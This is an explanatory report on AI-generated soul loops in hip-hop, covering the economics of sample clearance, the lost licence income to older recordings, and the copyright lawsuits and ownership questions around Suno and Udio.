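| Studio and engineer | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Clearance agent | $1,700 | $850 | $0 |
| AI company | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| **Total cost** | **$14,100** | **$11,355** | **$10** |
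| **What the rapper keeps** | **$5,900** | **$8,645** | **$19,990** |

The replay pays four working musicians about seven times what the cleared sample pays the fund for session players. If a generated loop replaces a replay, the publisher and songwriter lose as much as if it had replaced a sample, while the old record's label loses nothing. The rapper gains almost everything the others lose, so money largely moves to the rapper from the owners and players of older music and from musicians for hire. Whether that is bad depends partly on who gains and who loses, since an unknown rapper may need the money more than Sony does but perhaps not more than a retired bassist does.

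In *Bridgeport*, Judge Guy didn't expect his rule to make samples too expensive, because an owner could never charge more than it would cost to re-record the passage. Here, though, using the original recording costs $6,650, including the agent's fee for that half of the work, while the band and studio for a replay cost $3,905. A label can charge the difference only if the producer thinks the original sounds better than a replay. A producer who wants the mood of 1973 rather than a particular song can now use a $10 subscription instead, which makes it harder for owners of obscure records to charge thousands.

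But cheap licences existed before generators became popular. Tracklib, which sells pre-cleared samples, charges $50 on its basic plan for more than 90% of its catalogue, plus 2% to 20% of the new song's revenue, depending on the sample's length. At 10%, the rapper would pay $2,050. In February 2024, two months before Udio's public test version, Tracklib removed the upfront fee for its more expensive subscriptions. Tracklib's *A Sampling Revolution* (2024) says that more than 400 labels, publishers and artists supply it with music. Tracklib (2025) has since offered major labels a deal with a higher upfront fee and a lower royalty on the recording.

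A producer who was going to use Tracklib costs the owners about $2,000 by switching to AI, not $12,400.

### The loss across the market

The annual loss of licence income is

*L* = *N* × *g* × *c* × *v*,

where *N* is the number of sample-based hip-hop songs released in a year, *g* is the share with a generated main loop, *c* is the share of those that would otherwise have used a cleared sample from an old record, and *v* is the average value of the lost licences.

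Nobody has published *N* or *c*, so the two cases below assume values for both. In the low case, *g* is 10%, roughly the share of producers in Tracklib's 2025 survey who generated parts of songs, and *v* is about the price of a pre-cleared sample. In the high case, *g* is 50%, just under Young Guru's guess, and *v* is the top of Fowlkes's range for both fees, without royalties.

| | Low case | High case |
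|---|---|---|
| Songs released (*N*) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with a generated main loop (*g*) | 10% | 50% |
| Share that would have cleared an old record (*c*) | 1% | 20% |
| Average licence value (*v*) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Licences lost | 50 | 5,000 |
| **Income lost per year** | **$100,000** | **$100 million** |

The high figure is a thousand times the low one because *g* differs by a factor of 5, *v* by a factor of 10, and *c* by a factor of 20. If only *c* fell from 20% to 1% in the high case, the loss would be $5 million. Guru could therefore be right about how common generated samples are even if the owners of old records lost very little.

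The value of *c* is probably low. A producer who now generates a loop might otherwise have used a library loop, hired musicians, or sampled an old record without telling anyone. The rapper in the example needed 2.7 million streams to recover her $11,700 in clearance costs, and an artist who expects 50,000 streams will not spend that much. People Under the Stairs tried to clear the samples on their 2002 album *O.S.T.* but cleared only one, from a record owned by a bowling-ball company. According to Thes One, RCA didn't care about a small release "unless it sold a million records". Counting more of these small releases would raise *N* but also lower *c*.

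Major labels, by contrast, have long had clearance departments and have much more to lose from a lawsuit, so a loop generated by one of their producers is more likely to replace a licence, and an expensive one. So *v* has to be the average for the licences actually lost, not for all samples. One payment like the $115,000 in Steely Dan's deal would exceed the entire loss in the low case.

Researchers could estimate *c* from what producers did before they started generating loops. If a group of producers had released 400 sample-based songs over the previous three years and cleared old records for 20 of them, 5% would be a reasonable first estimate. That might be too low for recent years, because recognition software has made hidden samples easier to find and so riskier to leave uncleared.

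The formula leaves out two further losses that would not show up in a count of missing licences. First, producers may pay less for the licences they still buy. If owners still sold 5,000 licences a year but had to cut their average price of $12,400 by 10% to compete with generators, they would lose $6.2 million a year. Second, owners could lose money from settlements and lawsuits over uncleared samples, which is sometimes the only income that an old record earns from hip-hop.

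### Credit, attention and control

A cleared sample usually puts the old song's writers in the credits of the new one. Listeners can then look up the original, and streaming users share playlists of records their favourite producers sampled. When a generated loop replaces the sample, the old record doesn't get these new listeners. Another 100,000 streams would earn the old recording only about $400 at the rates assumed above, but for a singer whose last album came out in 1975, new listeners may matter more than the money.

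This loss probably falls mostly on obscure artists, whose records are easier to replace than hits and who had more to gain from being discovered. But producers are more likely to disguise an obscure sample and leave it uncleared, in which case the original artist got no credit anyway unless a sample hunter recognised the record.

When message boards revealed which rare records producers had sampled, shops started selling those records at higher prices to buyers around the world, and none of that money went to the musicians who had played on them.

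Owners also lose some control. O'Sullivan could keep his song off a rap album, but if a songwriter refuses a licence today, the producer may generate something with a similar feel instead. Whether the law gives the songwriter any say over that is a separate question.

### Musicians, libraries and clearance agents

Musicians who make new music for sampling may have more to lose than the owners of old records. They sell soul loops with no famous song behind them, and a music generator offers the same thing. At WAVS, a library of newly made samples, royalty-based samples need no clearance on an independent release until the song passes 1 million streams, and then their makers receive a share (WAVS's *Royalty vs Royalty Free*). In the company's worked example, the maker of a sample that plays for more than 90 seconds gets 15% of the publishing income and 15% of the artist's part of the master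 recording (WAVS's *How are royalty splits calculated*). On the song with 4 million streams, those shares would be $600 and $2,400, or $3,000 in total.

Under WAVS's rule, a producer owes the musician nothing unless the song does well, so a generator saves a beginner very little. The saving comes on hits, where a producer who generated the loop keeps the 15%, which could be worth far more than the subscription.

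Musicians can struggle to get paid even when the sample is real. Four musicians made "MSD PT2" in 2018, and Kanye West used it in an early version of "Hurricane" that he played to 40,000 people in an Atlanta stadium in 2021. The released version didn't contain the sample. In May 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered West and three of his companies to pay $438,558, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jury orders Kanye West to pay over $438,000 over unauthorized sample*. The musicians' lawyer said no other artist would use the piece after West had used it. West's spokesman said the other side had spent millions on the case and had wanted $30 million. The musicians' company plans to appeal over the released song. Few people who make loops could afford such a lawsuit, and a star who can generate a loop with AI doesn't have to take one of theirs.

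Session players can lose work when producers stop ordering replays and when they stop hiring bands to play something new. If 2% of the 25,000 songs with generated loops in the high case would otherwise have used the four-person band, musicians would lose about $1.5 million a year in wages and benefits. That is much less than the $100 million in lost licences, but nearly all of it would have gone to people who play for a living. The Decoder contrasts established songwriters, who gain from faster work, with session musicians and studio assistants.

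Martin Clancy, who chairs an AI ethics board at the engineering association IEEE, told Fortune in 2024 that most musicians and producers already needed two or three other jobs. He thought free AI samples endangered the livelihoods of everyone below Taylor Swift, "like 98% of people". That is not a measured figure, and most of those people don't play on hip-hop records, but he is right that the work at risk is mostly not done by stars. Players are also arguing with the labels about money from the AI generators. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* reports that the musicians' union sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 over recordings the labels had licensed for AI use.

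Clearance agents lose their fee when a generated loop replaces a licensed sample, though they can still earn one when somebody samples another person's AI song, as Drake did with "BBL Drizzy". Deborah Mannis-Gardner, who owns DMG Clearances, has not published figures on how much business has been lost. Her *Why AI is sampling and how that will affect the future* (2026) argues that AI output always depends on the music behind it and that AI companies should therefore license music much as samplers do. She has an obvious interest in that arrangement, and she overstates the case when she says that AI can never generate anything new. She concedes the main practical problem, which is that a sample licence names one old record and states what its owners get, while it is often unclear how much any particular recording contributed to a generated track.

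In 2023, The Ringer had asked her about a nearly identical case, in which a producer uses AI to invent an Earth, Wind & Fire sample. She replied that the producer would have to license every one of the band's songs that the AI had drawn on, and that clearing a real sample would probably be cheaper. In the example above, the real sample costs $14,100 and the generated one $10. The real sample would be cheaper only if the law made somebody pay for the old records used to generate the other.

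## Whether a generated sample is free of other people's rights

A generated loop that costs a producer $10 can end up costing more if it infringes someone's rights. To check for infringement, a lawyer would ask whether the loop copies a master recording or a composition, whether it imitates a recognisable singer, and whether it matters how the generator's developers obtained their training data. In the United States, an old song's writers and publishers pose a greater legal risk to the producer than the label that owns the recording.

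### Copying a master recording

The owner of a master recording has narrower rights than other copyright owners. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act limits those rights to copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording". They do not cover a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", however closely it imitates the old one, so a replay needs no licence from the label. Judge Guy read this sentence about independent fixation strictly in *Bridgeport*.

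Much of the soul that producers like was recorded before February 15, 1972, the date federal copyright began to cover new recordings. The Music Modernization Act now protects those older recordings. An owner who has listed them with the Copyright Office can claim the same statutory damages as for newer recordings.

Congress wrote section 114(b) in the 1970s, when imitating a record meant hiring a band. Whether it also covers generated audio came up in a case against Suno by Tony Justice, a country singer who wants to represent independent musicians in a class action. He claimed, among other things, that Suno's songs were unauthorised adaptations of the musicians' songs. In its motion to dismiss that claim, Suno (2025) wrote that no output contains "anything like a 'sample'" from a training recording. Suno argued that because its software makes new sounds rather than stitching old ones together,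 even an output that sounded identical to a record could not infringe the copyright in that record.

That argument does not help against a claim over a composition. A month later the musicians filed an amended complaint, *Justice v. Suno First Am Complaint* (2025), which asserted rights in their songs as well as their recordings. On August 20, 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let the claim about outputs proceed. The musicians had not identified any output that resembled their own work, but they had supplied about 100 that resembled other people's. Saylor thought it plausible that Suno had also produced outputs resembling theirs, and said whether they could prove it was "a question for another day", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. Neither that report nor Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026),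 mentions a decision on section 114(b), so the argument still seems to be untested for music generators.

The nearest ruling, *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), concerns speech. Two voice actors sued a company that sold AI versions of their voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that a New York federal court dismissed their copyright claim over the clones because the clones were new recordings that mimicked the originals without reproducing them. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but its reasoning would apply just as well to a generated electric piano.

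Even the major labels, which have an interest in arguing for broad rights, have not challenged this point. In UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), they state that they are "not presently alleging" that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings, but they reserve the right to do so if the evidence shows that outputs recapture parts of those recordings.

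A generated sample could infringe a recording's copyright if the model had in effect stored a particular performance. Like a generator, an MP3 player calculates new numbers when it plays a song, but nobody would call the result an independent recording. If a generator returned a 1972 take with the same breaths and late snare, a court could reasonably treat it like an MP3. The labels describe one Suno output that opened with the spoken tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt never mentioned him. If those were his actual recorded words and not an imitation, the exemption for imitations would not apply, and under *Bridgeport* using even a second of them could infringe.

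The exemption is also doubtful when the producer supplies the audio. Suno's Covers feature makes new versions of uploaded files, with safeguards to stop people uploading music they don't own. If a producer gets a soul record past the safeguards and asks for a variation, any of the record's sound that survives in the result needs a licence from the label. It will also be hard to argue that the rest is independent of the uploaded file.

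### Copying a composition

Section 114(b) applies only to recordings, so it doesn't protect someone who reuses a song's melody or words. If nobody admits copying, the song's owners usually have to prove that the other side had a chance to hear the song (access) and that the new work takes enough of the song's protected expression (substantial similarity). A standard twelve-bar blues progression isn't protected, and two people who write the same tune independently don't infringe each other's rights.

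Training data may supply the access. In its answer to the labels, Suno (2026) admits that it built its model from tens of millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP. It is a weak defence for a producer to say that he never heard the old song himself. If the melody of the loop he copied came from the song, he copied the song indirectly, just as someone who samples a bootleg copies the original record. American courts have not yet applied this reasoning to a generator's user, but they have punished unwitting copying. In 1976 a New York court held George Harrison liable for using the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", even though it accepted that he had done so subconsciously.

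The labels' complaint contains the best-known evidence that a generator can reproduce old songs. Their testers described a recording's decade, genre and type of singer, and typed in its original lyrics. One prompt asked for a slow minor blues from 1969 with electric guitar and a gritty voice. The result set the words "the thrill is gone" to exactly the pitches that B.B. King sings at one point in his recording. Another output used James Brown's melody for a line of "I Got You (I Feel Good)". The labels also list 29 outputs that resemble Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", but that number means little unless we know how many attempts they made. The lyrics also gave the software a strong hint, because a melody has to fit its words, and a producer who asks for an instrumental doesn't provide that hint.

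Famous songs are probably the most likely to be reproduced by a generator. McBrearty (2026), in *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It*, notes that "Johnny B. Goode" appears online in covers, live versions, karaoke tracks and guitar lessons, which all repeat the same song. An independent country song may appear in the training data only once or twice, so McBrearty, a forensic musicologist, doubts that Suno's ability to reproduce hits shows much about Justice's songs. By the same reasoning, a generator is more likely to return a piece of a Motown hit than of an obscure 1973 record that a producer might otherwise have sampled, and the producer at least has a better chance of recognising the hit.

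A lawsuit filed on December 4, 2026 suggests the opposite, if the musician's account is right. Boles (2026) reports in *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* that Zachary Bishop, an electronic artist in Iowa who performs as Zanther, typed "Song in the style of Zanther" into Udio. He says that about 30 seconds of the result substantially reproduced the chorus of a song he had released in 2024. Presumably few karaoke versions of that song exist. But his prompt named him, which narrowed the music Udio might imitate, and most people who want a soul loop will not name an obscure artist.

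Nobody has published how often ordinary prompts return a recognisable melody. If one in 1,000 songs with generated loops contained one, then 25 of the 25,000 such songs in the earlier high case would use somebody else's tune. Producers could raise the rate by listening to, say, fifty results and keeping the catchiest, which they may like because they have heard the tune before.

Many soul loops contain little that a songwriter could own. Two common chords under a muted guitar pattern are unlikely to infringe a composition, but a sung hook easily could. Software that identifies records may miss a copied melody, because it usually looks for a matching recording and a generated loop is a new recording. For an important release, it may be worth paying a musicologist to compare the melody with known songs.

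A producer who samples an AI-generated cover knows which song it came from. In 2024 the rapper JPEGMAFIA reportedly sampled an AI-made soul version of "Turn On the Lights", a song by the rapper Future. Such a cover needs no licence for Future's master recording if it contains none of that recording's sound, but it does need one for the composition, as a replay would. It needs this licence even if the software generates a new tune, because the words are part of the composition too. Songwriters cannot refuse the standard American licence for cover versions, but that licence doesn't permit fundamental changes to the song or using pieces of the cover in a different song. The producer therefore has to negotiate with the publishers, who may refuse.

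### Imitating a singer

Copyright doesn't protect a voice itself, so singers depend mainly on state law. In *Lehrman*, the actors' trademark-style claim of false association and their copyright claim over the clones both failed. They could still sue under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a person's voice commercially without consent. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, describes the remaining case as mainly about the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity.

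California's best-known precedent is a 1988 ruling by a federal appeals court that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a widely known and distinctive voice to sell a product. Bette Midler had declined to sing in a Ford commercial, and the advertising agency then hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against unauthorised commercial use and expressly covers simulations. In some states, rights in a voice pass to the singer's heirs, which matters for soul because many of its stars are dead.

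A generated voice that merely sounds like someone from 1971 is probably safe to use. HOT 97 compared the voice on "BBL Drizzy" to David Ruffin's, but a passing resemblance is far from the deliberate impersonation in Midler's case. If Hatcher had typed Ruffin's name into the prompt, that would have been good evidence of intent. But leaving names out is not complete protection. The labels report that the prompt "70s pop" produced vocals that even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to tell from the real band. A producer who recognises the singer in a loop should discard it or replace the vocal. Speeding up the loop makes the voice harder to identify, but listeners can slow it down again.

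The current lawsuits over musical identity are against the AI companies, not their users. Independent artists led by the songwriter David Woulard have sued Suno and Udio under Illinois laws on publicity rights and biometric data. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports a proposed class action in which Isbell and other musicians accuse Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify them.

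### What unlawful training means for the producer

Suno and Udio may have broken the law when they copied recordings to train their models. A producer who later typed a prompt didn't make those copies, and the labels have not sued ordinary users over them.

Unlawful training would not automatically make every output unlawful. The person suing still has to show that a particular output is similar enough to a particular work. Some writers and artists have argued that every output is an adaptation of everything in the model's training data, but Suno's motion cites three California decisions that rejected this theory, in cases against Meta, OpenAI and the image company Stability AI.

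If the loop copies a song, the producer who releases it is liable, whatever happens to Suno in court. Ignorance doesn't excuse the infringement, but it can reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 per work, compared with a maximum of $150,000 for deliberate copying. Suno's paid plans don't remove this risk, because they transfer only the rights Suno has in an output, and Suno has no rights in someone else's melody.

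The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026. Warner has settled with both companies and Universal with Udio, so neither label appears in those rows.

| Case | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, over 560 recordings (2024) | No ruling on fair use; motions to decide the case due June 22, 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, over 60,202 more recordings (2026) | Suno asked the court to pause it until the ruling on fair use |
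| Sony v. Udio (2024) | Judge ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its logs by December 18 |
| Sony v. Udio, second case (2026) | Filed in July |
| Justice v. Suno (2025) | Claims over training, outputs and YouTube downloads going ahead |
| Woulard and others v. Suno and Udio (2025) | Filed in October 2025 |
| Round Hill Music v. Suno (2026) | Filed in August, seeking damages that could exceed $1 billion |
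| Bishop v. Udio (2026) | Filed on December 4 |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich (2025) | GEMA won on July 31, 2026; judgment open to appeal |

Under the timetable for the labels' first case, reported in PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), a producer who releases a generated loop now will probably not know until the second half of 2027, at the earliest, whether an American court considers Suno's training lawful. Two other plaintiffs, Poseidon Wave Music and the licensing platform Jamendo, withdrew their suits against Suno in August 2026, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026).

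The second label case greatly increases the potential damages. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would be $84 million for the first 560 recordings and about $9 billion for the other 60,202, although a court could award far less. Suno says the $200 minimum for innocent infringement should apply if it infringed at all, which would make the damages for the 60,202 recordings about $12 million.

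Using a newer model doesn't necessarily avoid the dispute. Suno promised in August to replace its older models with ones developed in partnership with the music industry, but Universal and Sony say it found a roundabout way to train its version 6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

Suno and Udio could also lose over how they obtained the recordings. YouTube scrambles the addresses of its media files with a changing code known as a rolling cipher. The labels say the companies illegally bypassed this code to download songs, a practice called stream ripping. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony pursue this claim against Udio in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Saylor allowed a similar claim against Suno in August. Suno admits using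 YT-DLP but denies that this was unlawful.

The labels argue that fair use is no defence to breaking a technical lock. If they are right, Suno could win its fair use defence for training and still have to pay for the downloads. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation, or about $150 million if each of the 60,202 recordings counts once, and producers would not have to pay any of it.

### GEMA v. Suno

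On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court became the first court to rule on Suno's training, largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany. GEMA had sued Suno in January 2025 over six well-known songs.

The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements, taken from a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Suno copied the songs in the United States for training, kept copies in Germany within the trained model, offered that model to the public, and reproduced the songs in its outputs. The court reasoned that a model from which people can extract a song must contain a copy of it. It compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly. A British court had taken the opposite view of an image generator in a case brought by Getty.

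The German judges applied American law to the training done in the United States and spent 30 pages on fair use before rejecting the defence. They also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had got around YouTube's download restrictions. American courts don't have to follow a German court's interpretation of American law. They may also give less weight to the downloads, which the labels have challenged in a separate claim.

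The outputs matter more to producers. According to Pinsent Masons, fairly simple prompts repeatedly returned music that was identical or very similar to the songs, so the court saw Suno, not the user, as the main creator of the infringing output. This supports someone who asks for a generic soul ballad and unknowingly gets a known tune, but only for the act of generating it. The case did not involve a producer who then put the tune on a record and sold it.

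GEMA represents composers, lyricists and publishers, so the case was about compositions. It doesn't show whether a loop that merely sounds like a Stax record infringes the label's rights. Suno has to stop using the six songs, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages that the court has yet to set. Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* argues that in practice Suno now needs a licence for all of GEMA's music, because the same reasoning would apply to any of it. Suno said in August that it was considering an appeal. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that GEMA's earlier case against OpenAI, which also concerned memorised songs, is already under appeal. The Danish society Koda is also suing Suno in Copenhagen.

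### Fair use and lost licences

An American court deciding whether unlicensed copying is fair considers four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno focuses its defence on purpose, describing training as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public" that leads to a new, non-infringing product. On this view, the model extracts general facts about how music works, much as a musician learns a style by listening, and copyright has never given anyone ownership of a style.

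Suno can point to two June 2025 rulings by federal judges in California that training language models on books was fair use. The judge in the Anthropic case compared complaints about competing books to complaints about teaching schoolchildren to write, but he did not excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated copies. The judge in the Meta case ruled for the company because the authors had little evidence of lost sales. He warned that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works.

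Universal and Sony build on that warning. They say that Suno copied whole recordings, which are creative works at the core of copyright, to make a commercial product that serves the same purpose as the originals. They also write that someone who would have licensed a recording can now generate "an AI-soundalike at virtually no cost", which closely matches Young Guru's remark.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a rival search tool on them. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle the music cases, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The labels can still compare Suno to ROSS, since both sold a product that competed with the owner of the material they copied. Suno can reply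 that its product makes new music, whereas ROSS's helped lawyers find existing texts.

A court may rule on song lyrics before the music cases are decided. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that a California judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at an October 2026 hearing in a case brought by music publishers. She complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. A decision in that case would influence the music cases, but it might depend on outputs that repeat lyrics word for word, and an instrumental soul loop has no lyrics.

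If Guru is right, his claim would strengthen the labels' case on market harm, because a label loses a sale when a producer cancels a sample licence after Suno makes something similar. Many AI companies call claims of lost licensing income circular. They argue that a market for training licences exists only if the law requires them, so losing that market can't show that the law does. That objection doesn't apply to sample licences, which labels were selling for decades before anyone trained a music generator.

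However, only some generated loops replace a sample that the producer would have licensed. Even if more than half of sample-based songs used such loops, the labels would have to show how many of those songs' producers would otherwise have paid to sample one of the labels' records.

Suno also has a good reply in section 114(b), where Congress chose to let a band replay a soul record even though the label loses a licence fee. Suno can argue that copyright isn't meant to prevent the loss of the same fee to a generated imitation. The labels' best answer is that the band learned the part without making an unlicensed copy of the record, while Suno copied millions of whole recordings to imitate them. The court would then have to decide whether harm from a lawful imitation counts against the copying that made it possible. The rulings on books don't settle this, because section 114(b) has no equivalent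 for books.

The labels may already have better evidence than Guru's guess. They know how many requests they received each year to sample soul and funk recordings, what they charged, and whether requests fell after Suno and Udio became popular. A fall could also reflect changing fashions in hip-hop, but AI would be a more convincing explanation if requests had dropped mainly for obscure records, which are easier to replace than hits.

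The generator companies' records could help as well. Udio must give Sony a sample of users' prompts and the tracks it made in response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The companies hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative. Such logs could show how often people asked for 1970s soul or funk, but not which results ended up on a record or whether the user would otherwise have bought a licence. Sony would have to ask the producers about those things.

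## Owning, registering and delivering a record with a generated sample

A generated loop may have no owner, even if it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. American copyright protects only what people create, so a rapper can own her verses and most of her record without owning the two-bar soul loop underneath. She may not notice this until a rival copies the loop, or until a label, distributor or insurer asks her to prove that she owns it.

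### What a person has to contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (January 2025) says that a work made with AI can be copyrighted only if a human author determined enough of its expressive elements. In the Office's view, typing a prompt does not meet that test with current technology. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* explains that generators add things the user never asked for, leave out things the user did ask for, and return different results for the same prompt. Someone who types a request for a slow soul ballad from 1971 with electric piano has supplied an idea, while the software has determined the chords, the melody and the piano playing.

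According to Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law*, the US Copyright Office wrote that the time and effort spent revising prompts is irrelevant to authorship, because copyright doesn't reward hard work as such. Picking the best of fifty results is probably not authorship either, although many samplers pride themselves on having a good ear.

A producer has a better claim to what he contributes himself. If he plays a bass line, uploads it and asks the generator to add horns, he can claim the bass line as long as listeners can still hear it in the result. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the Office as saying that a person can also own a creative arrangement of generated material, or changes that are creative enough in themselves. Speeding up two bars and repeating them is unlikely to qualify. Cutting them into eleven pieces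 and building a new tune from the pieces might, but the producer would own only the new sequence, not the sounds in it.

American courts have so far decided only the easy case, in which the person seeking copyright claims no part in making the work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that, by his account, his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. That refusal is not a ruling on the case, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship later. Thaler's case also doesn't settle how much a person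 has to do for a work to qualify for copyright.

Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the generator Midjourney and argues that this was like using a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The Copyright Office refused to register the image, and Allen's challenge was still before a Colorado federal court in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If he wins, a producer who refined a generated soul loop over hundreds of versions could make the same argument, but one who typed a single prompt would still have little basis for claiming copyright.

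Other countries may treat the loop differently. According to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a 1988 British statute gives copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them, though nobody has tested the statute on a music generator.

### One registration, part by part

Suppose an independent rapper wants to register a finished track. She wrote lyrics for a sung hook and typed them into a generator with a description of the music. Her producer cut up the result and programmed drums, and a hired bassist wrote and played a new bass line. Both men have signed their rights over to her, so she can claim the composition and the master recording together.

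| Part of the track | Who or what made it | On the application |
|---|---|---|
| Soul passage (piano, guitar, strings) | Generator | Excluded, both music and recording |
| Words of the hook | Rapper | Claimed |
| Melody and voice of the hook | Generator | Excluded |
| New pattern built from eleven pieces of the passage | Producer | Claimed, as an arrangement only |
| Drums | Producer | Claimed |
| Bass line | Bassist | Claimed |
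| Verses | Rapper | Claimed |

She would use the form's section for limiting the claim to exclude "music, vocal melody and recorded sounds generated by artificial intelligence" and include the lyrics, drums, bass, arrangement, performances and production. She would list herself, the producer and the bassist as authors, but not Suno. The arrangement is the weakest part of her claim. If the producer only looped two bars, she should leave it out, which would not weaken her claim to the rest.

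Registration matters because an American owner generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. Hiding the generated parts is risky because a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. But disclosing them would put the producer's use of a generator in a government catalogue that anyone can search, even if the producer had told nobody else about it.

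Researchers could get a little evidence about Young Guru's guess by counting the hip-hop registrations in that catalogue that exclude AI-generated music from the copyright claim. The count would only be a minimum, because it would miss everyone who hid the loop or never registered.

### What a rival can take

The rapper's track might open with the generated passage on its own, before the producer's rearranged version comes in. A rival who samples only that opening takes none of the registered words, drums, bass or arrangement. In the United States, he could probably release a song built on that sample without asking or paying anyone. He also has no contract with the generator company, so its restrictions don't bind him.

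The rapper wouldn't own a licensed soul sample either, but a rival who wanted to use it would have to pay the same owners. A rival who wanted a generated loop would have no such owners to pay, and may not even need to sample her record. Suno warns that anyone who can open a user's song may be able to reuse its prompt, so a producer who shares a loop by link could also be sharing the prompt. The rival wouldn't get the same loop from that prompt, but might get one close enough.

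Lacking copyright in a generated loop is a small loss for most rap songs, because listeners come for the rapper, and someone who copies the loop doesn't get her vocals. The loss is much more serious for loop producers, who sell only the loop. A producer who charges a share of the publishing for generated soul passages has no copyright to license. The customer is paying for the producer's speed and taste, and could stop paying if he learned there was no copyright.

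### Suno's terms, and what "owning" a song means

Suno's current terms took effect on September 3, 2026. The table shows the plans as advertised in late November, according to Terms.Law's guide and Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. The last column shows Suno's stated cap on its liability to a user who has subscribed for six months at the monthly price.

| Plan | Monthly price | Song downloads | Commercial use | Suno's rights transferred | Suno's maximum liability |
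|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 7 in total | No | No | $100 |
| Pro | $10 | 20 a month | Yes | Yes | $100 |
| Premier | $30 | 60 a month | Yes | Yes | $180 |
| Platinum | $120 | 120 a month | Advertised | Not mentioned in the clause | $720 |

Suno assigns Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any output that Suno owns, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026). But if a loop has no human author, there may be no copyright for Suno to own or pass on. Suno doesn't promise that an output will be protected by copyright. It also doesn't promise that using the output won't infringe someone else's rights, according to ConductAtlas' *No Warranty Output Will Not Infringe Third-Party Rights* (2026).

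In *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position*, the music lawyer Chris Castle compares this to a quitclaim deed, in which a seller hands over whatever interest he has in a house without promising that he has any. Castle writes for Music Tech Policy and argues for rights holders, but the comparison is accurate. A Pro subscriber "owns" a loop in the sense that Suno won't claim it or take a share of the income, but this ownership doesn't let him stop a stranger from copying it.

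Suno has made ownership harder to understand by changing its wording. It used to tell paying users that they owned their songs, but after settling with Warner Music in November 2025 it told them that they "generally are not considered the owner", according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. Yet Suno's marketing page *Royalty Free Music* still called them owners in April 2026. Castle quotes a Suno FAQ that gives Suno ownership of songs made on the free plan, but Terms.Law finds no such statement in the current terms. Beatselector Magazine wrongly told musicians that they might be entitled to only 1% to 10% of the income from generated songs, when Suno claims no share from paying users. Because the wording changes, it helps musicians who need to know their rights to save a copy of the terms on the day they download a loop.

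The Warner deal also led to the limits on downloads. Until September, paying users could download without limit. Now they must use a download on a song before they can release or sell it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. This hardly affects people looking for samples, who can listen to fifty versions online and download only the one they want. A song and all its stems count as one download, and Premier subscribers can export as much as they like from Suno Studio.

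Other rules are easier for a producer to break. Suno's terms forbid recording audio as it plays, even for subscribers, though hip-hop producers have long sampled that way. Producers may not release anything made with Suno's remix features on any plan. Suno may also watermark its files, and users must not remove or obscure the watermark to hide where the audio came from. The terms allow ordinary editing, so a producer who speeds up a loop for musical reasons should be safe even if the watermark doesn't survive.

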